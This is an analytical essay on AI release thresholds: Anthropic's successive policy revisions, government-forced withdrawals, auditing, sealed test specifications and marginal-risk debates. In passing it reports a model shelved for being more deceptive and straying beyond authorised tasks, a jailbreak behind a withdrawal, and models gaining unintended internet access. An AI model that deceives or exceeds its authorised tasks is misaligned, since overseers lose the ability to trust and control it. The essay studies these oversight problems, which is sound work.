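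Opus 4.8 was the first model Anthropic judged under the new wording. The company ran only automated tests on it, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, because it was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged below the threshold. But Anthropic had made that judgement under the old wording, and Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on parts of two biological tests. Running only automated tests on a weaker model is reasonable if the earlier judgement was sound and the definition really had not changed.

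Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, two weeks after the change, and concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Mythos 5 was too weak at developing open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

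That finding is hard to distinguish from "significantly help", the wording that Anthropic had just removed. Under the old definition, the company would have had to argue that the weapons could not cause far more harm than COVID-19, or concede that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Even if the old and new definitions gave the same answer for past models, they could differ on this one, and the change in wording may well have determined the official result.

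The threshold probably had less effect on the safeguards. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for biology, chemistry and cyber security. Under its policy, Anthropic will extend its existing protections to more uses for a model over the novel-weapons threshold, covering the most likely routes to such weapons. Fable's extra classifiers did roughly that. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a launch in which the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. In the apps, blocked questions went to Opus 4.8 instead.

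*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic had twice added protections without confirming that a model had crossed the relevant threshold, first with Opus 4 and then with Mythos 5. It proposes intermediate warning levels so that outsiders can follow such decisions. A level defined as "materially speeds up expert teams" would have covered Mythos 5 and given Anthropic a written reason for adding protections.

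For the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. It was more definite that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. An outside review of the evidence, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, points out that the judgement on novel weapons relied heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test MCNAIR could identify for that threshold dated from May.

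### The US government intervenes

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both. According to Lawfare, access returned on 1 July, after the company and the government reached an agreement.

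Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that a narrow, non-universal jailbreak had triggered it (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). Anthropic's 2025 biological protections were meant to stop only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one would not count as a failure by that standard. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the government was applying a different, unpublished standard. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would also not by itself explain the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which vetted partners used without Fable's extra safeguards.

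Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry invented the rules as they went, without standard processes or a shared set of facts. Officials may have had good reasons, since they can draw on secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI, which a company's tests can't reveal. But nobody seems to have fixed in advance which result would lead to a withdrawal, or what Anthropic had to repair before restoring access.

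The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. No published criterion is known for this request either, and according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to disclose information about its testing framework. The government may have thresholds that it keeps secret. These could still restrain officials, but developers couldn't design their tests around them.

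### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

The clearest example of a threshold affecting a decision is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI cleared for release only after strengthening its protections. OpenAI had fixed the capability threshold beforehand, but not the standard those protections had to meet.

OpenAI's next decision followed alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, a head of safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in these tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The company's biological and cyber thresholds had no reported part in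 the decision.

A release rule based only on dual-use tests would have missed this problem, because a model can have the same biological and cyber capabilities as its predecessor and still be less safe to release if it is more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model while it improved monitoring. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

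This decision was about safeguards. The policy does set a minimum standard for them, requiring Anthropic's classifiers to be at least as robust as its first version from 2025. Amodei was referring to a higher standard for more capable models, but no published score defines that standard. If Anthropic decides in January that the classifiers are good enough, outsiders will therefore have no number to check the decision against.

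Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary steps towards rules that should eventually become law. It proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. According to Johnson, Amodei favours letting a federal body stop companies from training new models until they have matching safeguards. This would make delays like this one compulsory, but someone would still have to define "matching".

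### How Anthropic's thresholds have moved

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the changes. The table leaves out version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023, and version 3.2 of 29 April 2026, which dealt with oversight.

| Version | Main change | Stated reason | How close models were |
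|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Drops tests specified in advance and a fixed safety buffer | Fixed tests may miss new risks, be too cautious or go out of date | All models still had baseline protections |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and splits the one for AI research in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than the next level of protection | Seven weeks before Opus 4 |
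| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | No longer requires security against sophisticated insiders | The main threat is many users with a jailbreak, not theft by a few employees | Eight days before Opus 4 |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations to the industry | Overall risk depends on all developers | Mythos Preview entered internal use the same day |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more precisely | Readers found the wording unclear | Five days before the announcement of Mythos Preview |
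| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefines the novel-weapons threshold | To match the threat more closely | Two days before Opus 4.8, two weeks before Mythos 5 |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold | To capture only the start of dramatic self-improvement | Four months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold |

The most important change for release thresholds came in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. The first version specified which tests to run and required a safety buffer and new tests every three months. Version 2.0 replaced the specified tests with a requirement that Anthropic make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Outsiders no longer had a fixed test to check, but the burden of proof was now on the company. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 under this requirement seven months later.

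Anthropic had also found some of the old requirements hard to meet. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, and did not design its tests in one area to establish the required buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed buffer. The longer interval may have produced better tests, as Anthropic argued, but the new rules also meant that the same conduct would no longer violate the policy.

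Version 2.1 also dropped a promise to define tests for the next level of danger by the time Anthropic had a model at the current level. Anthropic explained that capabilities do not naturally come in levels. The promise would have applied seven weeks later, when Opus 4 became the first model with the higher protections. By then the company had tests for the higher weapons threshold, so the change made little practical difference in biology.

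Some changes made a threshold easier to cross. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out this ability with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold. A new threshold for models that could carry out sabotage had a similar purpose, and Anthropic believed that several of its past models would already meet it.

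The other new threshold, for automated research, proved especially hard to define. Version 3.1 specified that AI must double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Five days after this version took effect, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend but did not cross the threshold, because it attributed them to causes other than AI-assisted research.

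Version 3.4 then also excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In a stock market filing on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic stated that this model had not met it. Both statements can be true because the definition covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

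Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop a release. The policy calls for measures such as stronger security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company and outside review of its risk reports. It requires delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

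These dates don't prove that Anthropic changed any threshold so that it could release a model. Staff read a definition most closely when they have to apply it, so they are likely to find its flaws shortly before a release, which is also when they know most about how the model will score. Anthropic could have avoided suspicion by judging Mythos 5 under both definitions of the novel-weapons threshold, publishing both results, and using only the new definition for later models. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after announcing the six-week delay. Version 3.4 was still current then, and it still had no cyber threshold.

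## How can outsiders check that a threshold was set in advance and kept?

To check a release threshold, an outsider needs to see the rule as it stood before testing, the complete results, and what the developer then did. Developers usually publish only part of this, and they choose which part. Critics could question Anthropic's new definition of its novel-weapons threshold because the company publishes dated versions of its policy. They would not have known if Anthropic had changed a cut-off in an internal test plan instead.

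A small change in test method can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a form of the test with one right answer per question. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder, multiple-answer form it recommends. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. Under a rule that required further tests whenever a model gained more than 5 points on its predecessor, only the harder form would have triggered them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the easier form to avoid such a trigger, since SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a developer that ran both forms could publish whichever result it preferred.

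### What has to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a biological test secret. Published questions can end up in training data, and readers can learn from a detailed question about weapons which steps matter. Attackers can also use high scores to choose which model to try to jailbreak.

Some secrecy protects the company's commercial interests. Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for removing text from a pilot risk report: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The second ground is harder to take on trust because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's. Anthropic therefore showed the removed text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate.

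METR had similar access when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic removed both the title and the text of one appendix from the public version, so readers can't tell what it covers.

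### Dated versions and sealed specifications

The simplest remedy is for the developer to publish each version of its rule with a date and mark every change. Without that record, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening of the rule. As of May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites, so readers had to compare those texts themselves or rely on the company's summary. Other companies do less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed twelve frameworks in December 2025, found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

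Marking changes to a threshold doesn't prevent them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects a leading company to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz would rather companies honoured a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people preparing a release tend to find reasons to dismiss it.

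Most published policies leave out the test cut-offs, so publishing a dated policy doesn't commit the developer to them. A developer can commit to a secret cut-off with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The developer writes the full specification in a file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's fingerprint before testing. Afterwards, it gives the file to a trusted third party, who recalculates the fingerprint. If the developer has changed even one digit, the two fingerprints won't match. Without the random string, if the file contained only a whole-number cut-off from 0% to 100%, anyone could discover it by calculating all 101 possible fingerprints and seeing which one matched.

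A developer could get around this method by sealing ten specifications with cut-offs from 50% to 95%. If the model scored 72%, the developer could reveal only the one with a 75% cut-off. The developer could also run the test privately before sealing the specification. The third party should therefore hold the specification from the start, accept only one for each test, and record any later version as an amendment. It also needs evidence, such as dated computer logs, that testing had not begun by then. A government testing institute could do this, and could also judge whether the cut-off was sensible, which a fingerprint can't show.

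### What the STREAM standard requires

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the reporting standard STREAM, a checklist for published reports on chemical and biological question sets. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and they revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which scores would rule the danger in or out, and whether the developer set them before the test |
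| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how the developer checked the graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools |
| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | Which results would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret them, and any notable disagreements |

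A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The developer loses no points for leaving out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. This lets a developer keep a biological threshold secret while that body confirms it was set before the test.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A report on a badly designed test can score well if it lets readers see the test's flaws. The first version also leaves out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, although these are harder to interpret from published reports than question sets are. Ho and Berg found that question sets were the only biological tests with clearly interpretable published results, partly because readers could usually see example questions.

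*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. The Opus 4 report did best in its coverage of a set of general biology questions, where it at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria.

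None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them into a verdict. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally without publishing them, though by 2026 it was publishing cut-offs for eight biology tests.

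Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a steady improvement. When the reviewers added human scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had answered the harder form of the test.

All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. For release thresholds, they mainly suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected. This is weaker than a binding rule because the company could still change its mind, but outsiders could see when it departed from its forecast and ask why.

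### What outside testers can confirm

A complete report can still be wrong, but outside testers can check the scores by putting their own questions to a model without protections. SecureBio did this in April 2026, when it had a week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter.

SecureBio has published principles that deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. It discloses which model versions it received and says publicly if its access was insufficient. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results.

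Even an honest tester sees only the versions the developer supplies. A week is long enough to run question sets, but not a laboratory trial with novices. If the tester doesn't know the developer's cut-off, it can confirm the score but not whether the model crossed the threshold. Giving the tester the sealed specification before the test would solve this last problem.

Sharing unprotected models also creates risks. After incidents in other organisations' computing environments, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had asked every outside tester of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices.

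### Anthropic's own review in October 2024

Outsiders can't detect some breaches from a model's answers. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several shortcomings. An outsider would have needed different evidence to find each of the three below.

| Shortcoming | Evidence an outsider would have needed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The dates of the test rounds |
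| Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step | The prompts and settings |
| The tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin for growth in model scale | The test design and the reasoning behind the margin |

The late test is the easiest to check and probably matters least. Anthropic said that the extra days had allowed better elicitation. It had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report and thought their absence was unlikely to have hidden much capability. The safety margin is a more serious problem, because Anthropic had promised a precise margin without knowing how to measure it. It had no method that could predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

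Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the review, since outsiders would have struggled to find the last two shortcomings. But a voluntary review reveals only what the company notices and is willing to admit. Employees may notice more, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave them more channels for reporting possible breaches of the policy and a way to make informal inquiries.

### The classifier gap

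In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to run its biological classifiers on contractors' conversations, a much larger failure than any of these. According to Constantin, whose account quotes the company's risk report, about 50,000 people had access to the affected platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 per person, between May 2025 and April 2026.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the systems that review suspicious traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

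Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. This is fairly reassuring for such a large number of exchanges, but it depends on Sonnet 5 recognising disguised requests, and attackers who expect a filter try to disguise theirs.

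The best way to find the gap would have been to list every route to the model, send the same test request along each one, and confirm that the classifiers blocked it and the system recorded it. A company or an auditor could repeat this with little effort after every change. An outside test of the public model would not have found the gap, because the classifiers were working on that route, and a good system card would not have revealed it either.

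Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. The company's own monitoring also missed this problem, which it noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### What an audit could add

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, calls for giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. An audit of this scope could have found the classifier gap.

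The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all developers of leading models. At the next level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest. No audit available today could therefore prove that a determined developer had not replaced its rule after testing. An audit could still make the replacement harder to hide, because the developer would have to keep its test logs, internal messages and staff interviews consistent with the false version.

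Auditors also have to check enough of the evidence. Suppose a developer has wrongly marked five of 200 answers, which could bring a model below its cut-off. An auditor who rechecks 20 answers at random has only a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to recheck about 90. With a small test, it makes more sense to recheck everything.

The proposal would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving to or from AI companies. Standard terms would keep developers from seeking out a favourable auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. An audit's findings would expire once the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a developer changed its filters.

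Few companies commit even to auditing themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored seven of the twelve frameworks 0% on internal audit. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice, but outsiders can't hold it to checks it hasn't promised.

### Who could delay a release?

A review published after a release can show that a developer broke its rule, but it can't enforce the rule. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, a month after the company announced Mythos Preview. METR reviewed the version of the report it first received, then published a second review that anticipated changes to the public version. The review led to a better record, but it dealt with automated research and had no power over any release.

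Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report. This power does not allow the Trust to delay a model.

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) accepts that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI. It would have developers publish a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. A company could release a model and replace it between two risk reports, so a check on the release itself has to happen before launch. A reviewing body could receive the sealed specification before testing and the full results afterwards, and then have a fixed number of days to check whether the developer had followed the rule. The developer would wait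 for its answer before launching the model. Without a deadline, a slow reviewer could block a harmless model indefinitely.

Experts support outside checks but disagree about what should follow from them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They saw conflicts of interest as a challenge, because a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold.

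The experts did not agree on what a company should then do beyond disclosure. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that they are.

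## Should release depend on thresholds at all?

The most consequential criticism of release thresholds has come from people who helped create them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024 and had since joined the company, led the rewrite of the policy. Other critics think that a model's capabilities are the wrong thing to measure, or that withholding a model mainly hurts people who would use it for defence.

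### The case for thresholds

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and three Berkeley colleagues (2025) argue that companies must learn to refuse to release a model. They wrote in June 2025, soon after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Google had also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyber attacks. The researchers consider thresholds one of the only mechanisms that might make a company willing to say no. A company that has put a threshold in writing also finds it harder to argue later that the threshold was never important.

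Thresholds also give companies a reason to prepare early. Google thought that a later version of Gemini might reach its critical level within months, so it sped up its work on protections. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for more dangerous models. In 2026, Anthropic still counted this as a success, crediting its policy with the classifiers it built against chemical and biological misuse and saying that some other companies had since built similar ones. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without such a policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure, however, whether the result was worth the effort.

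A threshold should also cost very little for a model that is nowhere near it, since the developer only has to run the tests.

Critics reply that these benefits shrink as the danger grows. A threshold makes a company prepare only if the company can meet the requirement without too great a burden. Anthropic could meet the requirements for its first set of stronger protections, but thought the later ones might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Karnofsky found that staff worked with much less urgency towards such remote goals, and now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. But an achievable target may fall well short of what a dangerous model requires.

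Thresholds may also restrict harmless models, because the tests often can't identify which models are harmless. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question. Any model in this zone gets the stronger protections, whether it needs them or not. Unneeded protections are a modest burden if they block only a narrow range of requests, but the burden is very large if the rule requires the company to stop.

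### Would one company's pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main argument against pausing while its competitors continue is that less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its influence on safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Whether a pause would reduce the risk depends on how much it would change what rivals do. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 5. A pause would remove Anthropic's 1 point. If losing Anthropic's research and example raised the rivals' share to 7 points, the total would rise from 6 to 7, and the pause would have done harm. If their share rose only to 5.5, the total would fall, and the pause would have helped. Nobody can measure this effect, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive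 to overestimate it.

Karnofsky adds that a pause would probably fail as a warning, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. A public pause might persuade others to join if every leading company wanted to slow down but feared being the only one. A company that pauses in the zone of ambiguity, before it can show outsiders any clear danger, may also look alarmist. Karnofsky now considers it a mistake to have imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for serious harm to be prevented but late enough to convince governments to act.

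Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of this but see drawbacks in giving up the promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to address the shared problem. They think Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks now that the promise is gone. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic partly did this later in 2026, when it proposed legislation.

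Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it, particularly because Anthropic had added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which they think help make up for the lost promise. They also thought it would have been worse for Anthropic to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use an escape clause when the time came. The escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. They prefer that a company openly admit what it won't do.

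Mowshowitz warns in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that pointing to worse competitors can justify almost any release if holding back would be expensive enough. The escape clause in Anthropic's old policy applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to do so. The objection is mostly right, although the new policy still calls for delay in some cases where Anthropic has a clear lead.

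Later events suggest that both sides were partly right. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks, without waiting for their competitors to do the same. A leading company can therefore tolerate a short delay on its own. But six weeks is far less than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might eventually require, and neither company was responding to a model crossing a published capability threshold.

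### The incentive not to find danger

The more a company stands to lose when a model crosses a threshold, the more reason its staff have to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure of this kind at Anthropic before the rewrite, because declaring that a model had reached the higher levels could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but wanted to remove the pressure.

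Developers can also protect themselves by testing less thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a developer that builds the best possible hacking tools around its model may learn that criminals could do the same. If it cannot prevent that, it must admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous product. They conclude that outside groups should lead this kind of testing.

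Reducing the consequences of a risk assessment makes it easier to answer honestly, but it also makes the answer matter less. As Williams and Freund note, a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't cause the same reaction as a pause. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised a related concern that danger may rise gradually and never set off an alarm if there is no fixed line that can halt development.

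One later event fits Karnofsky's account. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, after it had stopped requiring a pause at that threshold. However, it made the announcement in a stock market filing, where misleading investors can be illegal, so it may have been candid for that reason rather than because the consequences were lighter. The temptation to deny that a model had crossed a threshold would also be weaker if someone other than the developer made that judgement. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them.

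### Was the old policy a promise?

Some people outside Anthropic had relied on its policy as a firm commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against any later temptation to abandon it. Mowshowitz also quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since explained that he was describing where the lines were, and that Anthropic could always have moved them.

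The policy's text gives each side some support. It allowed revisions from the start, and Williams and Freund describe its commitments as conditional in principle because of the escape clause. But the first version of that clause covered only an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it would pause on its own. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, concedes that staff presented the commitments as much more binding than they turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism.

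Some critics don't want Anthropic to return to the old rule. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company responsible for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gives a practical reason for holding it responsible. The only enforcement for a voluntary threshold is the anger that follows when a company abandons it, so forgiving the company too easily would make the next threshold worthless. A developer whose commitment depends on what its competitors do could avoid much of this trouble by stating that condition prominently at the start.

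Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the commitments did harm by seeming firm, which strengthened the case for relying on voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas replies that the commitments were meant to show that such rules worked so that lawmakers would adopt them. Both effects are possible, since the laws that followed require companies to have frameworks but let them choose most of the thresholds.

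### Is capability the wrong thing to measure?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testers can't tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The model that writes it may never receive the malicious part, so it can't reliably refuse unless it refuses to write emails at all. They also argue that most questions an attacker would ask in biology concern ordinary laboratory work. Whether a model is dangerous therefore depends on who uses it and what defences they meet.

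Some researchers recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a way to do this. An analyst considers which defences already exist and how they could improve in response, including with help from the new model. For instance, if an email filter catches phishing messages equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes excellent phishing emails may add little risk.

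This is a strong argument against treating a test score as a measure of harm. But it applies better to a 2024 chatbot than to a 2026 agent, which can carry out a simulated attack even if its user has little skill. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. Estimates of marginal risk can also go out of date as quickly as test scores. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting those flaws.

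Choosing a baseline is even harder. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* supports using marginal risk in general, but notes that some companies' policies now let them lower their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker protections. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently state whether their baseline includes modern AI.

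If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that from competitors' models, every company can be cleared to release even when the releases together raise the risk. Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one. Either model alone would raise the chance of a successful attack by 2 percentage points, and the second would add nothing. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk given the other's release, but the chance would not rise if both held back. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because each expects the others to do so.

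The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the whole idea of marginal risk with an analogy. It imagines a laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other careless laboratories would be a poor excuse for this one. At that rate, one laboratory has an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and ten have a 70% chance of causing at least one. The analogy suits accidents better than misuse, because every careless laboratory adds its own risk, while a second model may give an attacker nothing new. A company that uses its competitors' releases to excuse weak protection against misuse therefore can't use the same reasoning for the risk of losing control of its own model.

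Choosing a baseline is also a problem for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would reserve the most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. An open model could then be far more dangerous than anything released a year earlier and still avoid those checks, if closed models had advanced even faster. The paper also finds that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

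Using marginal risk changes what is measured, but someone still has to decide how much added risk is too much. The fixed baseline and absolute limit suggested for open-weight models would also avoid most of these problems for closed models.

### Does withholding a model hurt defenders?

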